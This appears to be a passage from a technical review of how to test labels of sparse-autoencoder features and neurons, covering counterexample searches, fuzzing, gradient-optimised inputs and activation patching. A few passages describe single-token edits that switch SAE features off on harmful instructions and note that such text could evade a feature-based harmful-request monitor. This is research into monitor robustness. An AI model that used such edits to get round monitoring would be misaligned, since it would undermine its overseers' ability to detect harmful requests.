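The 100 highest-ranked features became the candidates. The main experiments repeated this for 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, using two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The average $d$ of the candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. If the values follow a normal distribution, a $d$ of 1 means a random reasoning text activates the feature more than a random web text does about 76% of the time.

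One collection consisted of difficult mathematics problems and the other of questions from many fields. In the Gemma models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both collections. This is some evidence against the idea that the ranking finds features for reasoning in general.

### Inserting a few words

The next step, token injection, tested whether a few tokens were enough to activate a candidate feature. The team found the tokens in the reasoning texts on which each feature was most active. They then inserted three of these tokens, two pairs, or one sequence of three into web texts and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as placing them at the start or scattering them through the text, and classified each feature by the largest effect.

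In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates were sensitive to the inserted tokens. This range includes small effects. Adding up the 1,400 candidates gives a clearer picture:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's $d$ | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

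Taking the best of eight attempts slightly favours finding an effect. With 500 texts in each group, chance alone would push fewer than 1% of features past a $d$ of 0.2. In some configurations, the inserted tokens had more effect than actual reasoning. In Gemma 3 4B, tested with the mathematics problems, the average $d$ was 1.40 to 1.47 for inserted tokens and about 0.9 for reasoning text compared with web text.

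The result varies by model. In two Gemma 2 models tested separately, inserted tokens had a large effect on at most 8% of the candidates. The comparison was with unaltered web text, so some of the increase may come from disrupting the text. A stricter control would insert three unrelated words in the same places.

Token injection is a fair test only if the inserted words don't also introduce the concept. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should activate when someone inserts "Golden Gate Bridge". But adding "therefore" to a recipe doesn't turn it into an argument, so if a feature labeled "reasoning" activates there, that counts against the label. The feature could still respond to reasoning itself as well as to such words.

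### Why an autoencoder might prefer the cue

The team also offers a mathematical reason to expect features that follow cue words. It represents the activations for a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a recurring cue such as "wait". The random part $g$, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. An SAE with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the sum of its feature values shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

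Suppose $a = b = 1$, the varying part covers 100 directions, and $\lambda/2 = 0.3$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Each of the other directions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so almost all of them disappear. The team proves a limit on how much of their squared size can survive on average:

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

In this example $u = 3$, and the limit is about 0.003, so less than 0.3% of the varying part remains.

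The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If a model represented all its reasoning partly along one direction, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. The theory explains how features for cue words could arise, but it doesn't rule out genuine reasoning features. The researchers present it as motivation for their experiments.

### Counterexamples written to order

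The remaining candidates showed no clear response to the inserted tokens. The team tested up to 20 of them per configuration, 248 in all, by having Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples.

For each feature, Gemini received the tokens and reasoning texts that activated the feature most, with the activation at each token. It proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects, such as sentences that begin "First, I need to". In each round, it then wrote five texts that matched the hypothesized pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning texts that had activated the feature.

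The team ran each text through the model under study and compared the feature's highest value with two thresholds based on $M$, the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts. A text without reasoning counted as an unexpected firing if the value exceeded $0.5M$, and a paraphrase counted as a missed firing if the value stayed below $0.05M$. Values between the thresholds counted as neither, so a borderline activation couldn't refute the label.

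The search for each feature ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had at least three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then reviewed the evidence and classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. The result was the same for another 126 features, which came from other models and other ways of ranking candidates.

The published texts allow a closer look at some of these decisions:

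| What Gemini thought the feature detects | Text meant to contain no reasoning, but active | Paraphrased reasoning, but inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract nouns such as "process" and "topic" | An editor circles an awkward sentence | Subtracting 27 from 100 by borrowing |
| Formal words such as "categorize" and "break down" | A safety manual that categorizes workplace hazards | Splitting a large software task into smaller parts |
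| First-person plans with "need" or "should" | Checking the recommended tyre pressure and finding the low tyre | Dividing 17 candies between two children |
| Openings such as "To do this, I need to" | Planning how to arrange a bookshelf | A statement that ethical risks in AI are greatest during data collection |

The first row is convincing because the editor example doesn't involve reasoning and the subtraction clearly does. The tyre example is more doubtful, since finding the tyre that needs air is a simple kind of practical reasoning. The statement about ethical risks gives a conclusion without any steps, so the paraphrase may have removed the reasoning. The tyre and ethical risks examples are therefore weak counterexamples, although the candies example still counts against the explanation of the feature with the tyre example. People who don't know the activations should check such texts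 before anyone counts them as counterexamples.

### What none out of 248 means

Three counterexamples of each kind are enough to refute the claim that a feature always tracks reasoning, but they don't give an error rate. Suppose a feature responded wrongly to only one in ten of the texts written as potential counterexamples. If each text were an independent trial, ten rounds with five texts of each kind in each round would still have a 79% chance of producing at least three counterexamples of each kind, so a fairly reliable feature would usually fail the test.

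The speed of the search suggests that most of these features weren't very reliable. The team reports the number of rounds for 153 features, and for 31% of them the search found three counterexamples of each kind in the first round. If a feature were wrong on one text in ten, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10,000. Only three features went through all ten rounds. But these texts were written with knowledge of what activated the feature, so the failure rate on other text could be much lower. To estimate that rate, the team would need a set of reasoning texts and near misses chosen before anyone looked at the feature.

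The definition is also strict. A feature for first-person planning could be useful and accurately labeled, yet fail as a reasoning feature because it doesn't respond to third-person arguments. The researchers acknowledge that a feature might respond to both cue words and reasoning, or that many features might represent reasoning jointly. They tested only features that ranked highly in their comparison with web text. Some web text presumably contains reasoning too, which could have lowered the rank of a genuine reasoning feature.

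The result would be much easier to interpret with a positive control, which would run the same procedure on features whose labels are known to be right and check whether any pass. Neither the main experiments nor the list of appendices includes one. If the procedure also rejected a good feature for Python code or French text, its rejection of all 248 candidates would mean little. For an abstract concept like reasoning, the team could train a classifier on reasoning in many styles, confirm its accuracy on separate texts, and run its output through the procedure as if it were a feature.

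A small steering experiment is less informative than the other tests. The team strengthened three top candidate features in Gemma 3 12B while the model answered questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The study describes the results as "minimal changes or degradations in accuracy", and its abstract mentions only minimal changes. But two of the features caused large drops on GPQA, from 37.9% to 13.6% and 20.2%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and the steered model may often have failed to give a usable answer. The edit added twice the feature's maximum activation, which could disrupt a model whatever the feature represents, so the drops aren't evidence that the features encode reasoning.

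The counterexamples are better evidence. Selecting candidates and inserting tokens took only about an hour per configuration on one GPU, and the search with Gemini took about two more. Anyone who wants to call a feature a "reasoning feature" could reasonably be expected to run such a search first.

### Agents that revise the label

A language model can use the counterexamples to improve a label as well as to reject it. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them, and revises them after seeing the activations. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods, both in predicting activations and in generating text that activates the feature.

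In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a similar system. For each proposed label, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. It runs all 24 texts through the model and scores the label on seven measures. It then revises the label to address the weakest scores and repeats.

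One feature had the label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The highest-ranked revised label was "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts". The original label didn't mention that the text was in French.

Matched controls work best when each one changes a single part of the label. For the French feature, these could be a formal French manual, an informal English chat about a broken printer, and an informal French chat about cooking. If the cooking chat activated the feature, "tech troubleshooting" would not belong in the label. Ma and colleagues propose writing labels as separate components, which should make the parts to test easier to identify.

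Twelve texts of each kind are too few for a precise estimate. If all 12 positive texts activate a feature, its true activation rate on such texts could still be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. The agent that proposed the label also writes the texts, so it may overlook the same exceptions in both tasks.

To find out whether revision helped, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original label of each feature with up to four revisions. They counted a win for revision if any of the revised labels ranked first:

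| Model used as the agent | Features | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

They conclude that revision consistently beats the original label, but the comparison favours revision because it sets four revisions against one original. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude were close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini was well below it. The figure expected by chance is lower if some runs stopped early or the revisions were nearly identical. With only two revisions, it would be 67%. Even so, the win rates alone don't show that a typical revision was better than the original.

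Revision can also make a label worse. Another feature seemed to respond to several unrelated subjects. Its top-ranked label, "Coding snippets and equations", came from the part of the system that searches for features, and the original label, about medical research, ranked second. The revised labels, including one about pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms, ranked below both. The labels performed similarly, and the system correctly treated this as a sign that no single label was adequate.

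The same seven measures were used to guide the revisions and pick the winner, so the win rates don't show how the labels would do on unseen tests. Research on image models suggests why such tests matter. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks a neuron's label by having an image generator draw it and measuring how often the pictures activate the neuron. For one neuron, pictures of a "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, but pictures of "small round beards" had a rate of only 0.26, so the second label was probably wrong.

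In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Ji and colleagues' labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. But their method uses this same test to remove bad labels, which partly explains the high score. Each neuron in the network's final layer corresponds to a known class, so labels there can be compared with the right answer, which is a more independent test. The two methods were practically tied on it, with similarity scores of 0.791 and 0.794, though the final layer may be an easier case.

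Checking only whether the pictures activate the neuron also gives high scores to labels that are too narrow, just as "dog" had perfect precision for the neuron that responds to pets. An agent that learns only from cases where the label predicts firing and the neuron stays silent has the same problem, because it can always avoid those cases by narrowing the label.

A fair test of label revision would therefore set aside examples of both missed and unexpected firings before the agent starts. After the agent finishes, a different model would write new counterexamples, and the test would compare only the original label with the agent's final one.

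## Fuzzing and optimised inputs

People and language models that write counterexamples mostly test for mistakes they already suspect. Fuzzing can find mistakes no one suspected, because it changes inputs at random, thousands of times, and builds on the changes that lead to something new.

### The fuzzing loop

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails only when its input is the four-byte value `0xdeadbeef`. Random guessing would take about 4.3 billion tries on average to find it. But if the program checks one byte at a time and runs a new line of code after each correct byte, a tester who can see which lines ran can keep any input that gets another byte right and build on it. If each try changes one random byte, this search takes about 4,000 tries.

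Coverage-guided fuzzing automates the search for inputs that make a program fail. The fuzzer starts with a collection of valid inputs, called the corpus. It picks one, changes it at random, runs the program and records the coverage, meaning which parts of the code ran. If the changed input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus so that later changes can build on it. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input as a failure. It then repeats the process with another input.

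The failing inputs are often long and full of irrelevant changes, so testers shrink them. A shrinking program deletes a piece of the input, runs the test again, and keeps the deletion if the failure remains. It stops when any further deletion would remove the failure. A 2,000-character file that crashes a program might shrink to three characters, which makes the cause easier to find.

### Coverage for neural networks

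Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because almost the same code runs for every input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran all the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

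DeepXplore also recognized wrong outputs without asking people, by running several networks trained for the same task and treating a disagreement between them as a likely error. This method can't detect mistakes that all the networks share. DeepXplore then used gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the network, to alter images so that both disagreement and neuron coverage increased. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a picture of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. On average, DeepXplore found an error every second on a laptop.

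*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapted the whole fuzzing loop to neural networks. It adds noise to an image, or deletes, inserts or replaces one random character in a text. It then compares the network's activations on the new input with those on earlier inputs, rather than counting neurons, and keeps the input if the nearest match is more than a set distance away. In one test, a digit classifier contained deliberately poor code that could produce an invalid number. No image in the digit dataset triggered the error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did.

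### Doubts about neuron coverage

Odena and Goodfellow avoided neuron coverage because it was too easy to satisfy. Earlier research had found that 25 random images activated nearly all the neurons in a digit classifier, so a tester could reach almost full coverage and learn very little about the classifier's mistakes.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, checked whether raising coverage produces better tests. They took two standard methods for fooling image networks and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. With these they generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks and calculated 64 correlations for each of three qualities:

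| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

A "defect" here was an image that fooled the network. Requiring a search to raise coverage as well limits how it can look for such images, which may explain part of the result. Still, the result gives no reason to use coverage as a goal. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had suggested that the errors credited to high coverage probably came from the search for errors itself. DeepXplore would fit this explanation, since it searched for disagreement and coverage together.

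In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) retrained a person detector on images it had done badly on. Sometimes they also required that each image raise neuron coverage. Retraining made the detector more robust, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped.

One newer measure uses the variance of each neuron's values and how the values of different neurons vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original inputs are still in the test set. The measure's designers proposed ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the score depends on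 the order of the tests. In experiments, the order alone could lower it by up to 10.42%.

Current fuzzers still use neuron coverage. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) focus on making fuzzing faster rather than on guiding it better. Each of their tests specifies how far every pixel may change and requires the predicted class to stay the same. Their fuzzer changes and runs a whole batch of images together, instead of one at a time as older fuzzers do. It also takes larger steps where a specification allows more change. It processed up to 40 times as many inputs as a one-at-a-time fuzzer and found up to four times as many violations in the same time.

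### A fuzzing loop for a label

A label describes a single feature, so how many other neurons a text activates is mostly beside the point. The feature's own activation is a more direct guide. For a text that doesn't fit the label, a rise in activation is a step toward an unexpected firing. For a text that does fit, a fall is a step toward a missed firing. The loop could look like this:

```
corpus = starting texts, each with its activation and whether it fits the label

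repeat until time runs out:
    parent = pick a text from the corpus
    child  = swap, delete, insert or splice words in parent
    a      = the feature's highest value on child
    fits   = does child fit the label?  (yes, no or unclear)

    if fits is unclear:
        discard child
    else if fits is no and a is above the upper threshold:
        save child as an unexpected firing
    else if fits is yes and a is at or below the lower threshold:
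        save child as a missed firing
    else if fits is the same for parent and child,
            and a rose (for no) or fell (for yes):
        add child to the corpus

shrink each saved text
```

In an invented example, a feature has the label "musical instruments" but responds to whatever follows "played the". The upper threshold is 2 and the lower is 0.

| Text | Activation | Fits the label? | What the loop does |
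|---|---|---|---|
| "He sold the market stall." | 0.1 | No | Starts here |
| "He played the market stall." | 0.9 | No | Adds it to the corpus, because activation rose |
| "He played the market." | 3.1 | No | Saves an unexpected firing |
| "She played the violin for an hour." | 5.2 | Yes | Starts here |
| "She repaired the violin for an hour." | 0 | Yes | Saves a missed firing |

Deleting "He" from the unexpected firing leaves an activation of 2.9, so the deletion stays. Deleting any other word brings the value below 2, so the smallest failure is "played the market". The odd sentence about playing a market stall was a useful step because the loop didn't have to find both changes at once.

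Missed firings need a different kind of shrinking, because shortening a text can itself stop a feature from firing, as Tian and colleagues found. A better method starts from the inactive text and undoes its changes one at a time until only those that prevent firing remain. Here the only change is from "played" to "repaired". Both failures suggest that the verb matters. A revised label would need new tests, such as "played the fool".

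An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so a real search might not detect a change that brings the feature closer to activating. The loop could detect such changes by using the value that the encoder computes before it sets low values to zero. The loop might also keep finding trivial variants of one failure, such as "played the markets". TensorFuzz's distance check could reduce this if the loop saved only failures whose activations differ enough from earlier ones.

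Judging the texts would probably take more work than running the network. One run gives the values of every feature in an SAE, so a single changed text can test thousands of labels, but a person or model still has to decide which labels fit the text. To look for unexpected firings, a tester could run the network on all the texts first and judge only those that activate a feature strongly.

No published system appears to do exactly this. Gemini's search for counterexamples to reasoning features also measured activation after each round, but Gemini wrote the texts to contradict a hypothesis. The closest automatic method edits texts to maximise activation, whether or not they fit the label.

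### Using gradients to choose words

Random changes are unlikely to pick the right word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Gradients can narrow the choice by estimating how much each possible replacement, at each position, would raise a feature's value. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) use these estimates to shortlist 512 tokens per position, then run 32 changed versions of each text through the network and keep the best.

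If the search only tried to raise activation, it would produce gibberish. It therefore maximizes

$$f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

where $f(t)$ is the feature's value on text $t$ and $H(t)$ is the average cross-entropy, which is higher when a language model rates the text as less likely. A larger $\lambda$ favours fluent text. Thompson and colleagues search with eight values of $\lambda$ at once, which gives a range of results from readable texts to strongly activating ones.

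One run tests about 77,000 texts of 12 tokens each and takes about 200 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, a million features would take over six years, so the method suits a few important features better than a whole SAE.

One neuron in Pythia 12B responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search found that it also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample", which a tester might have to scan a lot of existing text to find. But the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs with different starting texts, so one run that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. The neuron also responded to many other things with activations below 5, and a search for the highest activations would miss most of them.

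In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 205 hand-picked SAE features. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to write a text that would activate each feature, given its Neuronpedia label and strongest examples. They counted only reasonably fluent results. The gradient search reached higher activations than GPT-4o for 97.3% of the features compared, and higher activations than the strongest examples from ordinary text for 95.1%.

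Some of these results exposed problems with labels and examples. GPT-4o wrote texts to match one feature's misleading Neuronpedia label, but the feature mostly responded to the number "1". Another feature's strongest examples mentioned recent celebrities, but the search got higher values with famous people from the past. These names would fit the label "celebrities" and would be counterexamples only to a narrower label such as "recent celebrities".

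A tester could aim the search at unexpected firings by banning words that fit the label. Thompson and colleagues used a similar rule when they looked for texts after which the model would predict "dog". They rejected any text that contained "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated the word. For a coffee label, a tester could ban "coffee", "espresso" and other words that fit. If the feature responded to "coff", the search might then find "coffin". This works best for labels whose words are easy to list. Finding missed firings requires searching for texts that keep the concept but lower the activation.

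### How one token changes SAE features

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used gradients to switch features off as well as on. They allowed only one changed token per text. For a text of $n$ tokens, they ran one search for a replacement at each of the $n$ positions and one search for a token to add at the end. They tested SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 on texts that included news headlines, film reviews and harmful instructions.

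They measured stability in two ways. One was the share of the most active features that stayed among the most active after the change:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(x) \cap I_k(x')|}{k}$$

Here $I_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features on text $x$, and $x'$ is the changed text. The other measure was whether a chosen feature switched on or off.

On harmful instructions in Gemma 2 9B, changing one token could reduce the overlap to roughly 20% to 30%. When the goal was to match the features of an unrelated text, changing one token could nearly double the overlap with them. The searches could switch more than 60% of the chosen features, and about 90% when the goal was to switch them off. They consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest values, probably because many of those never activate on any text.

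The changes had much less effect on what simple classifiers could detect from the language model's own activations. These classifiers detected one broad property per dataset, such as positive sentiment, and the share of texts they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The changes usually preserved the broad subject or tone, though they may have altered other information more.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini replace single words with synonyms. On average, this changed about 30% of the most active features but didn't switch any of the chosen ones on or off. For the switching-off test, they had chosen the features with the highest values, so the result fits the earlier finding by Huang, Jiang and colleagues that features far above the cutoff rarely drop out when text is paraphrased. The features for the switching-on test had the lowest values, so it is less informative that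 synonyms didn't switch them on.

These results measure stability, not how often labels are wrong. If an edit replaces "Wednesday" with "Philadelphia", a weekday feature should switch off, even though only one word changed. Li and colleagues assume that small edits usually change meaning only slightly, but an optimized edit may be an exception. They also read the features at the end of an added prompt, "The previous sentence is about", so a feature that was inactive there could still have been active earlier in the text, on the word it responds to.

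The same searches could test labels if they were restricted to edits that preserve the labelled concept. A feature that switched off after such an edit would have failed to fire on text that fits its label. Li and colleagues came closer to this by choosing several Neuronpedia features with clear, consistent labels and switching them off on texts that had strongly activated them.

### When optimised inputs mislead

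Researchers were optimising images long before they optimised text. They start with noise and adjust the pixels until a feature is highly active, then treat the resulting picture as a clue to what the feature detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) shows that someone who controls the network can make these pictures look like almost anything.

Researchers added a few units to an image classifier, including one that distinguishes photographs from optimized images. The altered feature copies a feather feature when the input is a photograph and a donut feature when it is an optimized image. Anyone who optimized an image for the altered feature would label the feature "donuts", although it responds to feathers in photographs. Altering every feature in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

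Ordinary networks have a milder version of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations caused by photographs of a class, such as cats, with those caused by an image optimised for that class. In the first two thirds of the network's layers, the optimised image's activations were about as similar to those of cat photographs as the activations of unrelated photographs were. Similarity increased only in the last third. An optimised image can therefore activate a feature through different activations in earlier layers than photographs do.

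In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimized images help people predict what activates a feature. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one they expected to activate a feature more. Optimized images helped somewhat, but had no clear advantage over ordinary photographs. Participants were right 60% of the time without examples, 68% with optimized images and 66% to 67% with other kinds of example, including photographs.

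Both studies are about images, and the effects may differ for text. They also concern using optimized inputs to explain a feature, which is harder than using them to refute a label. If the label "feathers" is meant to hold for every possible image, one optimized image of a donut that activates the feature refutes it. But that image doesn't show that the label is wrong for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore ideas, not to confirm them, and combining them with other evidence, such as natural examples.

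### Whether unnatural inputs count

An unnatural input refutes only a label that is meant to cover all inputs. Someone who labels a feature "musical instruments" after reading web text probably doesn't mean to predict how it responds to random strings of tokens. An unrestricted search could find such failures in almost any label, so the number of failures would be a poor measure of how useful the label is.

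But people who audit models may have to deal with unusual inputs. Users make typos and scanned documents split words across lines, and the neuron in Pythia responded to examples of both ("exmaple", and "exam" and "ple" on separate lines). Some people also write text to avoid detection. If a monitor relies on a feature to detect harmful requests, they can use any text that switches the feature off, even if it isn't good English.

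A limit on cross-entropy can exclude most gibberish. In Pythia 12B, 12-token pieces of ordinary text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat text scoring below 6 as reasonably ordinary. Graham and colleagues accept scores from 3 to 9, because very low scores often come from repeated words. In a small check, cross-entropy closely matched people's ratings of fluency. Some odd text still passes, such as "Priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if", which scored 3.81, close to the average for ordinary text.

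Another remedy is to make small edits to real texts, as in metamorphic testing. Replacing "played" with "repaired", for example, leaves an ordinary sentence, and if the feature stops firing, the cause is easy to see. Li and colleagues' results show that one strange token can have a large effect, so a person or language model should also check that the new word makes sense in the sentence.

Some unnatural failures can help a tester find natural ones. Every 50 rounds, Graham and colleagues have GPT-4o propose new texts based on the search's results. In another version, a language model rewrites most of the text but keeps the tokens that activate the feature most. A tester could rewrite a saved failure in this way, then measure the feature again and check whether the new text fits the label. If the failure still occurs in a fluent sentence, it also counts against a label meant to describe ordinary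 text.

Testers should report failures on natural and unnatural text separately, with the number of texts tried in each group and the fluency limit. If the results are combined, many failures on gibberish could hide how well the label worked on ordinary sentences, or a good result on ordinary sentences could hide a weakness that attackers could exploit. If all the failures are on unnatural text, the tester can keep the label but add "in ordinary English text". Anyone who wants to use the feature against deliberate evasion would then know that the label does not cover that use.

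## Counterexamples to claims about what a feature causes

A label can correctly predict a feature's activation on every possible text and still be wrong about the feature's role in the network. Suppose a feature labeled "years" is active on years and on nothing else. Later layers may get the year from somewhere else instead, or they may use the feature only to avoid putting a comma in "2003". Checking its activation on more texts can't expose this mistake, so a tester has to change the feature and watch the output.

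There are three common ways to change a feature's value. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, usually by setting its value to zero or to an average. If the model depends on the feature for a task, ablating it should make the model perform worse on that task. Steering the feature upwards means increasing its value, which should make the labelled concept more prominent in the model's output. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, copies the feature's value from the model's run on one text, the source, into its run on another, the base. If the feature carries a piece of information, the model should answer as if the base text contained the source's version of that information.

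### Swapping one year for another

Huang and colleagues illustrate their causal test with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", to which a good model answers 2024. The tester runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", saves the value of a neuron labelled "years", and copies it into the run on 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task. The test's score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of text pairs on which the output changes as predicted.

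Swapping a single neuron's value between 2000 and 2023 is a demanding test. A neuron that takes the same value on every year would pass any test of activation, but the swap would change nothing. Failing this test therefore refutes the claim that the model uses the neuron to identify which year it is, but not the weaker claim that the model uses it to detect that some year is present. Swapping in the value from "The year after college is" would be a fairer test of the weaker claim.

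Huang and colleagues used the year task only as an illustration. For their measurements, they chose tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs in the past tense and naming capitals. They grouped neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept, because one neuron was unlikely to be enough, and swapped each group's values between the two texts in a pair, using 256 pairs per task. The concepts covered about 80,000 labels.

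On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the most relevant labels worked about as well as swapping random neurons, though labels about numbers did better than random. On every task, choosing neurons by how selectively they were active on the relevant words in the test texts worked far better than choosing them by label. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The team found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

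The third method's success suggests that selective activation is a good guide to causal role, at least in early layers. If so, the labels may have failed mainly because they described activation badly, a flaw the same team's audit had already found. The experiment shows that people shouldn't use these labels to decide which neurons to edit, but it doesn't measure how often a description that is accurate about activation is wrong about the feature's causal role.

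### The subspace patching illusion

Successful interventions can mislead too. Researchers often use gradient descent to search for a direction in the activations along which patching changes the answer as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this search can find a direction that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The three-number model from Lamsiyah and colleagues, in which an edit raised the output through an unused pathway, is a variant of this argument.

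In the original version, a small network takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$. Its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. The output does not depend on $h_1$. It would change if $h_2$ changed, but $h_2$ is always zero, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

Let the source be $x = 1$, with hidden state $(1, 0, 1)$, and the base $x = -1$, with hidden state $(-1, 0, -1)$. Patching along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the base the source's value along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged:

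$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v = (-1,0,-1) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1, -1)$$

The output is now $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$, the same as the source's output, but $h_3$, which normally determines the output, is still $-1$. The two inputs differ in $h_1$, which does not affect the output, and the patch used that difference to change $h_2$, which is normally inactive.

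Splitting the direction into $h_1$ and $h_2$ reveals the problem. Copying $h_1$ alone from the source gives $(1, 0, -1)$, and the output stays at $-1$. Copying $h_2$ alone changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs. Copying both also leaves the output at $-1$. Only a patch along the diagonal between them changes the output, because it moves both values together.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model continues with the name that has appeared only once, here "Anna". Earlier research had traced how attention heads, which move information between tokens, pass along whether the repeated name came first or second. The neurons in layer 8 sit between those heads but seemed to contribute little. The team ran two searches for a direction that carries this position, one among those neurons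 and one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

| What the team patched | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| All layer 8 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
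| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the main name-copying heads don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. A fall of 100% makes the names equally likely, and a larger fall makes the wrong name more likely. Patching one direction among the neurons had a much larger effect than patching all of them, but most of that effect disappeared when the direction's component that can't influence the output was removed. The direction in the residual stream didn't have these problems. The team also found a direction among the neurons with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so a successful patch there is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

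### The reply, and what is still in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how networks spread information over many neurons, and that interpretability methods ought to find them.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the small network, $h_3$ is supposed to be the right direction. Removing the part of it that can't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ with this remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

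That loss occurs only if the remainder keeps its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder. They expect rescaling to increase the loss, but in this example it removes the loss, and the output is 5. The same happens with the illusory direction, because when a network has a single output number, only one direction affects that output. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works in either case.

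Their broader point is sound, because activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction may well include a component that has no effect. The important question is how much of the result depends on that component, and the two learned directions in GPT-2 differ greatly in this.

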